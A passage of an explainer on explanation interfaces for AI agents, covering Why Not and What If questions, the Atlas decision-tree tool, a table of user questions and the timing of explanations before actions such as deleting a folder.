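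No question type would have helped the researcher with the small sample, because people can't ask why a limit is 20 unless they know there is a limit. Suh and colleagues argue against relying on follow-up questions for this reason. Questions work when people know what they are looking for, but someone returning to a finished run first has to find out which decisions mattered.

Their program, Atlas, displays the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Its branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why it ruled any out. In a comparison with an ordinary chat workspace, 14 researchers reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions and their connection to the goal clearer, with much less effort. Such ratings can't show whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes. The tree also depends on the agent's record being complete. If the agent never recorded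 the sample limit as a decision, the researcher would still have to find it in the code.

Why Not questions remain important for agents. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), participants saw an explanation beside each step, but one complained that it didn't include the agent's reason for choosing one option over the others. Three wanted to ask follow-up questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* treats follow-ups as a separate question type, which lets users ask for a summary or a selection of an earlier explanation. A separate type makes sense for requests to shorten an answer, but "Why not the other option?" calls for the same kind of answer whenever a user asks it, so designers should still classify it as Why Not.

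Agents also raise questions about what people can still do. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which is not a study of users, also lists "Where should I intervene?" Jang and Sundar (2026) say in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that when several agents work together, users should be able to see how the agents reached a decision, so that they don't mistake coordination for validation. For example, if one agent writes a report and another formats it, a user might assume the second has checked the first one's facts.

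| What people may want to know | Nearest existing type | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the agent do? | What | *Let the Agent Do It?* |
| Why this option and not another? | Why Not | *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* |
| How does it know? | Why | Wachowiak and colleagues |
| What did it consider and set aside? | What Else, in its 2009 sense | Suh and colleagues |
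| How does this step serve my goal? | None | Suh and colleagues |
| What will it do next? | None | Wachowiak and colleagues |
| Can I undo this? | Control | *Let the Agent Do It?* |
| Did another agent check this? | None | Jang and Sundar |

MYCIN's HOW command answered the question "How does it know?" The current lists include this question under Why, but the robot study suggests keeping it separate. On the five-point scale, people rated questions such as how a robot knows that food is ready 0.37 points more important than why-questions, a statistically significant difference.

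What If also applies to agents, but answering it can take a lot of running time. The loan model processes a changed income in a fraction of a second. If an agent's run takes ten hours and its results vary, comparing five runs under the original instructions with five under changed ones takes 100 hours of running time. An interface could instead restart the agent from the decision in question, which avoids repeating the earlier steps but can't show what would have happened if one of them had been different. It could also ask the agent to predict the result, but language models have been poor at predicting their own decisions.

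The timing of an answer matters more for an agent than for a model that only returns a label. The phone's owner can read a Why answer an hour late and still call her sister. Before an agent deletes a folder, its user needs to know what the command will remove and whether she can restore it.
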